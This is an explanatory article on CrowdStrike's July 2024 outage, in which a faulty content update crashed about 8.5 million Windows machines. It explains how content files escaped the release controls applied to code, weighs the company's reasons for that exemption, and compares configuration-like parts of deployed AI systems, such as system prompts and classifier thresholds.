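# CrowdStrike's July 2024 outage and the exemption of content updates from code controls

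## Code, configuration and the checks a change passes through

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American company that sells security software to businesses, sent a faulty data file to its program on customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of those computers crashed. Such files describe suspicious behaviour for the program to watch for. CrowdStrike classed them as configuration rather than code, so it released them to all customers at once, whereas it released new versions of the program in stages. The outage raised the question, for AI systems and much other software, of whether data that controls how a program behaves should go through the same checks as the program.

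### A spam filter and its word list

Code is the set of steps a program follows. Configuration is data that the program reads to decide how to behave, and people can change it without changing the program. In a spam filter, the code compares the words in each incoming message with a list and moves the message to the junk folder if it finds a match. The list is configuration, kept in a separate file. If someone adds "lottery" to that file, the filter starts sending messages containing that word to junk.

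Engineers keep settings like this outside the code because changing code is slow: it has to be edited, rebuilt and installed on every machine. *Configuration Design and Best Practices*, a chapter of a Google handbook on running large systems, loosely defines configuration as a "human-computer interface for modifying system behavior" and recommends it when a rebuild would take too long.

Editing a list is often safer than editing a program, but a small edit can have a large effect. Adding "the" to a spam filter's word list would send almost every English message to junk. Google's engineers give the example of one bad firewall rule (a firewall filters a computer's network connections) that locks administrators out of their own system. They add that code usually reaches production, meaning the systems real users depend on, in small steps with review and testing, while configuration often has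 no tests at all. The Microsoft engineers who run the Azure cloud service think most configuration changes have a less dramatic effect than code changes. They still consider none of them free of risk, because a new setting can trigger an unnoticed fault in the code. For example, a spam filter might crash on blank lines, and the fault could go unnoticed for years until someone adds a blank line to the list.

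Configuration changes cause outages at large companies. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes a site where thousands of engineers changed the configuration thousands of times a day, and where configuration errors were a major source of outages. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, new program versions and configuration changes together trigger most of the company's incidents. Neither source compares the risk of a single configuration change with that of a single code change. A company that changes its configuration thousands of times a day will make many errors even if each change is unlikely to contain one.

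### When data becomes instructions

As the spam filter grows, users complain that the rule against "invoice" also catches real invoices, so the engineers allow conditions in the file, such as junking a message containing "invoice" only if the sender is not in the address book and the message has an attachment. Later they allow points, exceptions, and rules that refer to other rules. The file now holds instructions, so editing it is programming, whatever the company calls it. The code has become an interpreter, a program that reads instructions stored as data and carries them out.

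Google's engineers have seen people add instructions to file formats meant for data. Google's *Configuration Specifics* gives the example of a file that describes a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Somebody adds a "count" field so that one description can produce several machines. The field is an instruction to repeat something, which a program has to carry out, rather than a property of a machine. The chapter also warns about text values that look like plain data but contain complex code.

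In Dark Reading's *Taming Bad Inputs Means Taking Aim At 'Weird Machines'*, Sergey Bratus of Dartmouth College, a leader of the LANGSEC project on how programs handle input, argued that code which handles complex data behaves like a machine that the data programs, "making any input a program". LANGSEC's *The Tower of Babel* adds that for a complex enough format, telling valid files from invalid ones can be undecidable, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. No amount of checking or testing will then secure the program that reads them. Bratus's argument concerns complex data crafted by attackers. A plain word list is different because a short script can check every line. A file's label therefore matters less than how much the program does with the data in it.

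CrowdStrike's content files had features of both code and configuration. The company's Falcon sensor, a program that runs on each customer's machine, compares activity there with patterns that CrowdStrike sends from the cloud in content updates. In its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike wrote that the files hold configuration data and are "not code or a kernel driver" (a kernel driver is software that runs in the core of the operating system). But in the review's glossary, it likened the files to instruction manuals and defined each detection pattern as a series of instructions for the sensor. The part of the sensor that reads the files is called the Content Interpreter. Both descriptions are fair, since the processor never runs the files directly but the sensor acts on what they contain. The classification mattered because CrowdStrike had one set of checks for code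 and a lighter one for content.

### The checks on a code change

Large software companies put a code change through roughly the same sequence of controls before it reaches everyone: review, testing, a staged rollout and a way to undo the change. Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, described these code controls in a 2020 article that AWS (2021) reprinted in comments to NIST, the US standards agency. Like the Google and Microsoft guides, her article is a company's account of its own good practice, and it does not measure how often teams follow it.

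The first check is review, in which a second person reads the change. At Amazon, the release system blocks any change that a teammate has not approved, and the reviewer is usually the last person to look at it because the later steps run automatically. Reviewers judge whether the change is correct, whether it has enough tests, whether monitoring will show a problem and whether the team can undo it. Review catches mistakes that a person can notice by reading, so a colleague would question "the" on a spam list but would probably miss a blank line.

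Automated tests come next. A unit test runs one piece of the program alone, with stand-ins for everything around it, which makes it easy to reproduce rare errors. An integration test runs the pieces together on a system set up like the real one, using it as a customer would. Liguori also describes tests that send deliberately invalid input, and fuzz tests, which generate many inputs to see whether any breaks the program. A fuzz test has a decent chance of finding the blank line.

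The usual automatic check for a data file is a validator, which confirms before release that the file has the expected form. Google's engineers also want a check on meaning, because a well-formed file can still specify a thousand times more memory than the machine has. For the word list, a check on form would confirm that each line holds one word. A check on meaning might run the new list over yesterday's mail and raise an alarm if half of it went to junk. Both kinds of test mostly catch faults that somebody anticipated, and Google's engineers concede that test environments differ from production and probably do not cover every scenario.

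In internal use, which engineers call dogfooding, a company runs a new version on its own computers before any customer gets it. Microsoft describes one large team that releases first to internal users with a high tolerance for bugs, and relies on them to find most of the faults that would affect users. CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor in a similar way, first to staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Internal use finds faults that tests miss but everyday work exposes. But employees tend to use a product in similar ways. The Microsoft team releases next to customers who use a wide range of the product's features, to reach areas the team doesn't test much.

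After that the change goes to a canary, the first and smallest group in real use. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground because gas affected them sooner than it affected people. Google defines canarying as deploying a change to part of a system for a limited time and evaluating it, with the rest of the system as a control group. Suppose a new version of a web service fails 20% of the requests it receives. If the company releases it everywhere, 20% of all requests fail. If the company gives it only 5% of the traffic, 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of all requests fail, and the engineers still learn about the fault.

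Errors from a 1% canary can disappear among a service's ordinary errors, so the team has to compare the canary's error rate with the control group's instead of watching the total. Google considers comparing the whole system before and after the change a poor substitute, because usage varies with the hour and the day of the week. A canary catches faults that appear only under real traffic, and does so while they affect few people. How well it works depends on what the team measures and when. Failed requests and slow responses are good signals, but a canary run at three in the morning won't reveal a fault that needs heavy load.

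The canary is the start of a staged rollout, in which the change goes to successively larger groups and stops if a group shows trouble. The waiting period between groups is called the bake time. In Liguori's sample release, new code goes to a quiet region of the world, then to a busy one, then to three regions at once, then to as many as twelve, and then to the rest. Within each region it starts on a single machine or a similarly small unit, which typically handles at most a tenth of the region's requests. The system waits at least an hour after each of these small starts, at least twelve hours after the first region, and at least two to four hours after each later group. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region.

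Releasing a change to wider groups exposes problems that appear only at scale, on unusual hardware or in certain regions. Waiting between stages exposes slow faults, such as a program that uses a little more memory every hour until it runs out. Microsoft estimates that 24 hours will expose most hidden bugs, provided they include the service's busiest period.

Rollback returns a system to the version it ran before a change. It does not detect faults, but it shortens the damage once a fault has been detected. At Amazon, alarms on measures such as error rates start the rollback automatically, often before the engineer on call has begun to look. Google prefers rollback to a quick repair because a hurried patch may also be wrong. Rollback works only if the broken system can still receive the old version. An administrator whose firewall rule has cut the connection, for example, cannot send the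 correction over that connection. Google therefore wants an automatic reversal, or at least an automatic stop, wherever a change could make the operator lose control of the system. Desktop computers use automatic reversal when they restore the old screen resolution unless the user confirms the new one within a few seconds.

These checks take time, so the companies have faster procedures for emergencies. Amazon shortens the waits but keeps every step, and requires very experienced engineers to scrutinise the change. Microsoft lets a fix for the most severe kind of bug go straight to the affected systems. It can also push a change to all of Azure at once to protect against a critical vulnerability, though it says this is very rare.

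AWS and Microsoft both apply the ordinary sequence to configuration as well as code. AWS sends configuration through a separate pipeline with the same safety techniques, because a bad setting can hurt customers just as bad code can. Microsoft's *Adopt safe deployment practices* calls for equal rigour on "code, configuration, and all related artifacts". Configuration can also make a release safer. A feature flag is a setting that turns a feature on or off, and AWS suggests releasing new code with its flag off, then switching it on gradually. If something goes wrong, the team can turn the flag off again without rolling back the code.

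### The parts of a deployed AI system

A chatbot is also a program plus data that shapes its answers. Some kinds of this data take more work to change than others.

| Part | What it is | Can the company change it without retraining the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, often many billions of them, that the model learned in training and that determine how it responds to a text | No |
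| System prompt | The operator's written instructions, which the model receives ahead of the user's message | Yes, by editing the text |
| Safety classifiers and block lists | Separate models, or lists of forbidden words and patterns, that flag or block requests and answers | Yes, though a new classifier model needs training of its own |
| Routing rules | Rules that decide which model, server or setting handles a request | Yes |
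| Default settings | Values that apply unless the user picks others, such as reasoning effort, which governs how much working-out the model does before it answers | Yes |

A company can change everything except a model's weights while the model stays the same, and the effects on users can be large. A new sentence in the system prompt reaches every conversation that starts after the edit. A routing rule can send short questions to a cheaper model, perhaps without users knowing. Lower reasoning effort makes answers faster and cheaper, but they tend to be worse on hard problems. The company can also leave a classifier unchanged and move its cut-off, the score above which it blocks a request. Raising the cut-off slightly can let through requests the company meant to stop, and lowering it slightly can block a great many harmless ones.

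Even the weights are less fixed between trainings than the table suggests. A company can keep several trained versions and switch between them with a routing rule. It can also run the model on less hardware by rounding the weights to fewer digits, which can slightly change the answers.

New or retrained weights normally reach the public in a model release, which follows safety tests and comes with a published report. The other parts can change at any time. CrowdStrike's product had a similar division. The machine-learning models in its sensor shipped only with new versions of the sensor, so they went through the code controls, while CrowdStrike sent out the detection patterns separately, from the cloud.

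The system prompt fits the old categories worst. It is plain text whose whole purpose is to instruct. The model interprets it, but without the fixed rules of an ordinary interpreter, so nobody can reliably tell from the wording alone how a new sentence will affect answers on unrelated subjects. Checking the prompt's form is nearly useless because almost any text is well formed. Checking its meaning requires running the model with the new prompt on a large set of sample questions and comparing the answers with those given under the old one.

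## How a content update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines

### Two routes to a customer's computer

CrowdStrike's engineers ran unit, integration, performance and stress tests on each new version of the sensor before starting a staged rollout. Customers could then choose, for each part of their fleet, whether to run the latest version (N) or stay one or two versions behind (N-1 or N-2). A bank could try a new version on a few office laptops, for example, while keeping its cash machines two versions behind.

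On Windows, each new sensor version also went through Microsoft's certification programme. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), published on 6 August, lists certification as the final step after internal tests that included fuzzing and fault injection. The sensor was certified while running the content files current at the time, so the certification did not cover anything CrowdStrike wrote later.

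To make a content update, CrowdStrike's detection engineers wrote new rules in a cloud system, a program called the Content Validator checked them, and the company published them. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 24 September 2024 that the company released 10 to 12 content updates a day, which "were distributed to all customers in one session" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). The validator checked separately that each rule had the right structure, but the company did not run every new rule in a working sensor before publishing it.

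The choice between N, N-1 and N-2 did not apply to content. A hospital that kept its sensors two versions behind still got each content file at the same time as everyone else. CrowdStrike's reason for the short route was that attackers change their methods faster than it can release new sensors.

### From a detection rule to the interpreter

The file that caused the outage dealt with named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other, on one machine or between several. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), posted the day after the outage, the update targeted malicious pipes that the company had recently seen in common command-and-control frameworks, the toolkits attackers use to direct computers they have broken into.

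Sensor version 7.11 added a Template Type for monitoring named pipes. A Template Type is code inside CrowdStrike's sensor that collects facts about one kind of event and puts them in numbered fields. A Template Instance is a detection rule written for that type. It gives a pattern for each field and applies when the values in the fields match the patterns. CrowdStrike bundles the instances for a type into a numbered Channel File and sends the file to its sensors. The named-pipe rules were in Channel File 291.

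When a program creates a named pipe, Windows notifies the sensor. The sensor's code gathers the facts about the event into a list, and the Content Interpreter compares each value with the rule's pattern for that field.

A separate file, Template Type Definitions, records the number of fields in each type and the kind of data each field holds. The screen where engineers write rules takes its fields from this file, and the validator checks finished rules against it. For the named-pipe type, the file listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

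The mistake is easier to follow in a smaller example. Suppose the spam filter's manual lists three fields for a rule (sender, subject and attachment name), but the code that reads each message extracts only the sender and the subject. A rule that junks mail with a certain sender, a certain subject and any attachment name works, because the program doesn't need to check the attachment name. Nobody notices the mistake until someone writes a rule about attachments ending in ".exe" and the program tries to read a third value that doesn't exist.

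### Five months without a crash

Before CrowdStrike released sensor 7.11 to customers on 28 February 2024, its developers tested the new type with a fixed set of 12 automated test cases. They chose the patterns for the test rules by hand and always put a wildcard, which matches anything, in field 21. The interpreter therefore never had to inspect a 21st value, and all 12 cases ran without trouble.

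On 5 March the company stress-tested the type on a range of operating systems and workloads. In such a test, engineers use a rule that matches any possible value and measure how much it burdens the machine. The rule is in effect made of wildcards, so the test did not include the condition that would have crashed the computer.

CrowdStrike sent the first real named-pipe rule to customers the same day and three more between 8 and 24 April. None of the four used field 21, and all worked.

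On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in field 21. The validator had compared them with the definitions file, which listed 21 fields, and passed both. CrowdStrike later said it released them because of the tests done in March, its trust in the validator, and the success of the earlier rules. But neither the March tests nor the earlier rules had exercised field 21, and the validator was using the wrong number of fields.

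### What happened inside the machine

At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out the new version of Channel File 291. A machine that received it was unaffected until the next notification about a named pipe. The sensor's code then built a list of 20 entries, each holding the memory address of the record for one value. The new rule required a 21st entry, so the interpreter read whatever was just past the end of the list and treated it as an address.

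In the crash dump that CrowdStrike published, the next item in memory happened to be the record for the first value, and the sensor treated the opening bytes of that record as an address. The code checked for an address of zero, the usual sign of a missing value. This address wasn't zero, but it didn't point to valid memory, so the attempt to read from it failed.

Programmers call this common error an out-of-bounds read. It ranked sixth among software weaknesses in 2024 in the catalogue kept by MITRE, an American non-profit, according to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper that argues for proving programs correct mathematically.

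Such an error in an ordinary application would normally close only that application. But this part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code cannot fail and restart as an application can. CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to handle bad content without crashing, but according to the Windows error report, ordinary error handling cannot protect against this fault. Windows halted and showed its blue error screen.

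Microsoft has confirmed part of CrowdStrike's explanation about field 21. Using crash reports from customers, it found an out-of-bounds read in CrowdStrike's driver and found that the machine had read Channel File 291, but it did not analyze the exact link between the file and the fault. The two companies' published crash records agree closely. Both show the crash at the same instruction in the driver, and in both, the register that CrowdStrike identifies as the position in the list holds the number 20, which is the 21st place because the count starts at zero. CrowdStrike also ruled out null bytes (stretches of zeros) in the file as the cause of the crash.

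CrowdStrike restored a good version of the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after the release. The bad version could crash only Windows machines that ran sensor 7.11 or later and were online to receive it during that time. Mac and Linux machines do not use Channel File 291.

### One wrong number behind several failures

Several failures had to combine to crash a machine, and a working check at any one of four points would have prevented it. If the tool that builds the sensor had compared the definitions file with the code, it would have found the mismatch before February. One test case with a specific pattern in field 21 would have crashed a laboratory computer. If the interpreter had checked the length of the list before reading from it, the machine would have kept running. If staff had loaded the new file on a single office PC, that PC would have crashed at the next named-pipe event.

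Meyers called this a "perfect storm", but the failures were only partly coincidental. The screen for writing rules offered 21 fields and the validator accepted 21 because both depended on the definitions file, so the validator couldn't detect an error in that file. The measures that didn't depend on it were a length check inside the interpreter and a trial of the new rule in a real sensor, and CrowdStrike had neither in place for this update.

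At the hearing, Representative Carlos Gimenez asked whether somebody had gone outside the company's procedures. Meyers answered that staff had followed them and that the validator was at fault. If so, the same crash could have happened any day an engineer wrote a specific pattern for field 21.

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis lists six findings, each with one or more fixes. Where it describes a fix as complete but gives no date, the table uses 6 August, the day the company published the analysis.

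| What CrowdStrike found | What it changed | When |
|---|---|---|
| The build process did not compare the number of fields in the definition with the number the code supplied | The build tool now compares them; a check of all other Template Types found no further mismatch | Written 19 July, in use from 27 July |
| The interpreter did not check the length of the list before reading from it | Added two length checks, and corrected the sensor to supply 21 values | Length checks written 25 July; update for sensors 7.11 and later due by 9 August |
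| Tests of a new type covered too few kinds of pattern | Added tests with a specific pattern in every field, for all existing types | By 6 August |
| The validator contained a logic error | Barred anything but a wildcard in field 21 of these files; added a check that no rule uses more fields than the sensor supplies | The bar by 6 August; the added check due by 19 August |
| Only the first rule of each type had a trial when engineers created the type | Every new rule now has a test before release | By 6 August |
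| Rules needed a staged rollout | Added a canary, successive groups with bake time between them, rollback, and customer control over where and when updates arrive | By 6 August |

The first five fixes make a crash less likely, while a staged rollout limits how many machines crash. With a staged rollout on 19 July, the canary machines would still have crashed, but CrowdStrike could have stopped the update there. The root cause analysis explains in detail how each test missed the mismatch, but its entire finding on the rollout reads: "Each Template Instance should be deployed in a staged rollout." It does not discuss why the company had released content without one.

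CrowdStrike could block dangerous rules by changing the validator on its own systems, without changing customers' machines. The length checks were part of the sensor, so they required a sensor update, which the company expected to finish releasing three weeks after the outage. In written answers after the hearing, it told the House Committee on Homeland Security that those checks were in place, and Meyers's prepared statement listed the validator's new check among the completed changes. Both reports come from the company itself. It also hired two outside security firms to examine the sensor's code, and both had started by 6 August.

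### Repairing machines by hand

Restoring the good file on CrowdStrike's servers did not fix machines that had already crashed. The sensor stores content files on the computer's disk, and its driver loads early when Windows starts so that it can watch for malicious software that also starts early. Crashed machines therefore loaded the bad file again when they restarted, and many crashed again before they could download the good one.

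CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024), updated through 19 July, told customers to try restarting first, preferably on a wired network, which connects faster than wifi. Sometimes that gave the sensor enough time to fetch the good file. If the computer crashed again, someone had to start it in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows for repairs, delete the file whose name began with "C-00000291" and restart. If the disk was encrypted with BitLocker, which is built into Windows, they might also need a recovery key.

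Each repair was simple, but a large company had to do it on thousands of machines, some far from its technicians. Representative Mike Ezell of Mississippi told Meyers that in rural areas it could have taken days to get the right person on site. Meyers said he had offered to drive ten hours to help one customer. Virtual machines in the cloud needed no visit but were awkward to repair. An administrator could detach the crashed machine's disk, attach it to a healthy server, delete the file and move the disk back, or restore a copy of the disk saved before 04:09.

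The recovery methods improved over the next few days. Microsoft issued a tool that ran from separate boot media. Microsoft's *KB5042429* describes two versions. One repaired the machine automatically, though someone might still have to type the BitLocker key, and the other started the machine in safe mode for an administrator to finish the repair. CrowdStrike (2024) published instructions for similar boot images on 22 July. Finally, CrowdStrike found a way to remove the file without anybody at the keyboard, and Meyers told the subcommittee that most of the recovery happened after that. He remembered the automated method arriving "within the next day or so", but his prepared statement dates it to 22 July, three days after the outage. Microsoft had assigned hundreds of engineers to the problem by 20 July, and Microsoft (2024) later gave the number of support engineers as more than 5,000.

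CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by the evening of 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. The company calculated these percentages by comparing the number of connected sensors with the number before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% was close to normal.

These figures are shares of all Windows sensors, including those that never crashed, so they do not show what share of the crashed machines had been repaired. If a tenth of a company's computers had crashed, for example, 90% would have been online before any repairs. The figures come only from CrowdStrike, though no other organisation could easily have counted its sensors.

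### What the outage cost

Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines, less than one percent of all Windows machines. *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), which Microsoft published on 20 July, calls the figure a current estimate but gives no method. Microsoft's later technical analysis added that its crash reports covered only some of the affected machines, because the company samples the reports and receives them only from customers who agree to send them. Microsoft must therefore have used something besides a simple tally of reports. Members of Congress repeated the number two months later, some without calling it an estimate.

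The harm was out of proportion to that one percent because CrowdStrike's customers include airlines, hospitals, banks and government agencies. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some emergency call centres in the United States lost their dispatch systems. Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the hearing, said the outage also affected the Social Security Administration and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

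The most widely quoted estimate of the outage's cost is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure, published it on 24 July, while customers were still repairing machines. The estimate covers only direct losses to the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and excludes Microsoft. Parametrix estimated that 125 of these companies lost an average of $44 million each.

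| Sector (Fortune 500 companies only) | Parametrix's estimate of direct loss |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | $1.938 billion |
| Banking | $1.149 billion |
| Airlines (six companies) | about $860 million |
| Manufacturing (130 companies) | $36 million |

Airlines lost the most per company, about $143 million each. Manufacturers were almost unaffected, even though they have the highest revenue of any sector in the group. Parametrix built its model from its own monitoring data on thousands of technology services. It had a commercial interest in the subject, though that interest doesn't clearly bias the estimate in either direction.

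The worldwide loss must be higher than $5.4 billion if Parametrix is roughly right about the companies it covered, because its estimate leaves out smaller businesses, foreign companies, public hospitals, governments, and the time stranded passengers lost. Nobody at the hearing gave a worldwide figure.

Insurers were expected to pay a small part of the bill. Parametrix put the insured share of the Fortune 500's losses at no more than 10% to 20%, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because large companies bear the first part of any loss themselves and their policies have low limits. Fortune (2024) reported two other forecasts of insured losses, from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter ($300 million to $1 billion) and the risk analysts CyberCube ($400 million to $1.5 billion). All three forecasts date from the first weeks after the outage.

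Hospitals are the only area where researchers measured the disruption directly. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used a system they had already built to detect ransomware attacks. It probed American hospitals' internet-facing computers every few hours and recorded which ones stopped responding. On 19 July, it detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with usable data (34%).

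One of the two kinds of probe tested the connections through which hospitals share patient records with other software. Failures of these connections averaged 6 a day in the two weeks before the outage and jumped to 128 on the day itself, so coincidence is unlikely. The researchers also tried to identify the purpose of each of the 1,098 disrupted services. They judged that 239 of them, about 22%, were directly related to patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. More than half were either irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. In the scans of hospital addresses, 58% of the disruptions ended within six hours and 8% lasted longer than 48 hours.

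The study covered only hospitals that use the Epic record system. Its method could not detect computers that were not reachable from the internet, such as desktop PCs on a ward, or show whether staff had worked around a failed system. The study also did not examine what happened to patients.

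## The argument for releasing content without the controls on code

CrowdStrike gave its reasons for sending content to every customer at once in its preliminary review and in Adam Meyers's testimony to Congress in September 2024. Some are good, and engineers at other companies would recognise most of them.

### "Strictly configuration information"

Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that CrowdStrike had not treated content updates as code "because they were strictly configuration information". CrowdStrike had made the same distinction in its preliminary review.

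The distinction between code and content matters because a content update leaves the program in the kernel unchanged. The program that reads a new rule has already been through CrowdStrike's tests, Microsoft's certification and a staged rollout. If it can safely handle any file, CrowdStrike needs to test it thoroughly only once and can then send it new data as often as it likes. Similarly, if a spam filter's code handles every possible word list, nobody needs to retest the code each time someone adds a word.

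The argument depends on the interpreter coping with the files it receives, and it could not cope with the file of 19 July. The CrowdStrike root cause analysis reported, more than two weeks after the outage, that the company had finished fuzz-testing the named-pipe Template Type and was extending the tests to other content. To rely on the interpreter this heavily, the company needed those tests before it sent out the rules.

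The number of updates also makes a slow rollout difficult. There are about 11 content updates a day, so if each took five days to reach everyone, as an Amazon code change can, about 55 would be in progress at once. If machines in an early group began to crash, engineers would have to work out which update was responsible. A content rollout would have to take hours rather than days, and even a delay of hours matters when the content is meant to stop an attack.

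### What an attacker can do in a few hours

Meyers told the subcommittee that the threat landscape "changes sometimes minute by minute". In his written statement, *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), he traced CrowdStrike's emphasis on speed to the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a military combat method in which each side tries to act before the other can. He also compared the company's customers to a population with community immunity, because once CrowdStrike has stopped an attack on one customer, it can protect all the others against the same method.

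Suppose criminals start using a new tool against hospitals at nine in the morning, and CrowdStrike has written a rule to detect it by noon. If the company sends the rule to everyone at once, every hospital that is online has it soon after noon. If the company spends eight hours releasing it to earlier groups first, the last hospitals don't get it until eight in the evening.

An intruder can spread through a network in much less than eight hours. CrowdStrike (2026) said in announcing its *Global Threat Report* that criminal groups in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to others on the network, a measure known as breakout time. The fastest took 27 seconds. In one case the attackers began copying out data within four minutes of getting in.

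Criminals have also become faster, according to Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins. Some groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which may install ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now often installs the second group's tools itself. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that such hand-offs featured in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025.

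CrowdStrike and Mandiant both sell protection against intruders, so they benefit when customers believe that intruders are fast. Their numbers are also only an indirect guide to how long a new rule can safely wait. Breakout time indicates how quickly a hospital's staff must react once somebody is inside, but the safe delay for a rule depends more on how soon attackers take up a new technique after it appears.

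In its August *Threat Hunting Report*, CrowdStrike (2026) measured how soon attackers exploited software flaws after somebody published a proof of concept, meaning a working demonstration of the attack. Of the attacks on such flaws that CrowdStrike observed from January to June 2026, 88% came within 48 hours of publication. When a researcher published an attack on Linux in April, CrowdStrike found a group linked to Belarus using it about 20 hours later.

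If those attacks were spread evenly over the 48 hours, a four-hour delay to a rule would expose customers to about 7% of them (0.88 × 4/48). The share would be higher if attacks bunched together just after the rule was ready. But about 94% of what CrowdStrike saw in the first day of the Linux case involved testing with the published code, so some of the early activity is less alarming than it sounds. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) notes that earlier editions of the report counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard. This edition includes automated attacks, which probably makes attackers look faster than they would have under the old method.

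A delay of a few hours hardly matters against slower intruders. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders spent a median of 14 days in a network before anyone noticed, and 122 days in espionage cases. Most of them would still have been inside when a rule arrived four hours late. Customers also keep the rest of the sensor while they wait, including its machine-learning models. A staged rollout therefore weakens one layer of protection for a few hours, which does some harm, but much less than a comparison with 29-minute breakouts suggests.

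### A habit from antivirus software

Security companies sent out data like this long before CrowdStrike existed. Early antivirus programs recognised a virus by its signature, a sequence of bytes found in the malicious file and rarely anywhere else. The scanning program could stay the same for months, but the signature file needed a new entry whenever somebody found a new virus. Companies first distributed these files on disks, then over the internet, eventually several times a day.

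CrowdStrike (2024) appealed to industry custom in the executive summary of its review, writing that security products "routinely deliver content updates". Meyers said that, as far as he knew, treating content as code, which CrowdStrike has done since the outage, was not an industry standard.

The custom of releasing signature files without the controls on code is a weaker defence than it looks, because the contents of the files changed. A list of byte sequences is similar to a spam filter's word list. CrowdStrike's rules were regular expressions, which are patterns written in a small language for describing text, and they needed an interpreter. The company still released them the way it would a signature file, although they did far more.

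The industry had also had a warning in 2007, when a faulty update from Symantec, an antivirus company, caused blue screens on its customers' machines. Representative Eric Swalwell, who reminded the hearing of this, did not say whether the update was a signature file or a new version of the program. He said Symantec responded by releasing updates incrementally, adding an automatic rollback and removing code from the kernel. If so, at least one large competitor had decided years earlier that sending updates to everybody at once was too risky.

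### Forty thousand updates without such a crash

CrowdStrike's best evidence was its history. Meyers said the validator had been in place for over a decade, the company had released updates at the same daily pace since it began using them, and, to his knowledge, no update had caused this problem before. He said staff had followed the process on 19 July too. When the committee later asked in writing whether the company blamed a lack of quality control, CrowdStrike answered no.

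At 11 updates a day, CrowdStrike would have released 11 × 365 × 10 = 40,150 updates in ten years, or roughly 40,000. None had caused a worldwide crash by 18 July 2024, so an engineer estimating the risk of the next update that day could have used a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability in each trial is below about 3/*n*.

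The rule gives the largest crash risk per trial, *p*, that would still leave a 5% chance of *n* trials without a crash. That chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting it equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For 40,000 updates the limit is 3/40,000 = 0.000075, or about one in 13,000. The company sends about 4,000 updates a year, so at that rate it would average 4,000 × 0.000075 = 0.3 worldwide crashes a year. A record with no such crashes was therefore consistent with one every three or four years.

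Ten years without a crash give a limit of 3/10 = 0.3 crashes a year, whether the company sends one update a day or a thousand. For this yearly figure, "forty thousand updates without a crash" is the same evidence as "ten years without a crash", though it sounds much more reassuring.

The limit of 0.3 is a pessimistic reading of the record. If 19 July is included, one crash in about ten years suggests a rate nearer 0.1 a year, though an average based on a single event is very rough. At that rate, Parametrix's estimate of a $5.4 billion direct loss to the Fortune 500 implies an average loss of about $540 million a year. To defend the exemption on these terms, CrowdStrike would have to show that sending rules to everybody at once, instead of over several hours, prevented more harm than that. It might have, since 298 of the Fortune 500 were customers and a single ransomware attack can be very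 expensive, but nobody at the hearing estimated how much harm it prevented.

The rule of three also gives CrowdStrike too favorable an estimate, because it assumes that all updates carry equal and independent risks. Most of the 40,000 updates presumably used Template Types that had worked for months or years. CrowdStrike had released only four rules for the new named-pipe type before 19 July. Four successes are compatible, at the same 95% level, with a failure rate of 53% per rule, because the chance of four successes in a row would still be 0.47⁴, or about 5%. None of the four had a specific pattern in field 21, so none could have revealed the fault.

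Suppose that CrowdStrike had introduced 40 new Template Types in the decade (an invented number) and that only new types carried any risk. The clean record would then consist of 40 successes, and the limit would be 3/40, or 7.5%, for each new type, a thousand times the limit for each update. At four new types a year, the yearly limit would still be 0.3. But the risk would be close to zero on most days and high when engineers first used a new type. If the company started adding eight types a year, the yearly limit would double to 0.6, but its ten-year record would look just as good.

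The rules' risks of failure weren't independent, since every named-pipe rule relied on the same mismatched code. A long record of safe releases is a fair reason to release a rule quickly if it closely resembles thousands of earlier ones, but it is little evidence that a rule is safe when it uses part of the program for the first time. A company could use software to flag such rules by checking whether any earlier rule had put a specific pattern in the same field, and then send only the flagged rules through a slower release process.

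### How long to wait, and who can skip the wait

CrowdStrike now releases content in stages, so the remaining disagreement is about how much protection customers lose because of the delay. Meyers told the hearing that the company would go on sending updates as often as it needed to. He added in his written statement that it had made its changes "without compromising our ability to protect customers". If so, sending content to everyone at once had added very little protection, but he gave no figures to support the claim.

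The necessary delay depends on the fault. The bad file crashed a machine at its next named-pipe event, so releasing it to a small group of machines for an hour would very probably have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike also wants staged releases to catch bursts of false alarms and slow performance, which can take longer to appear.

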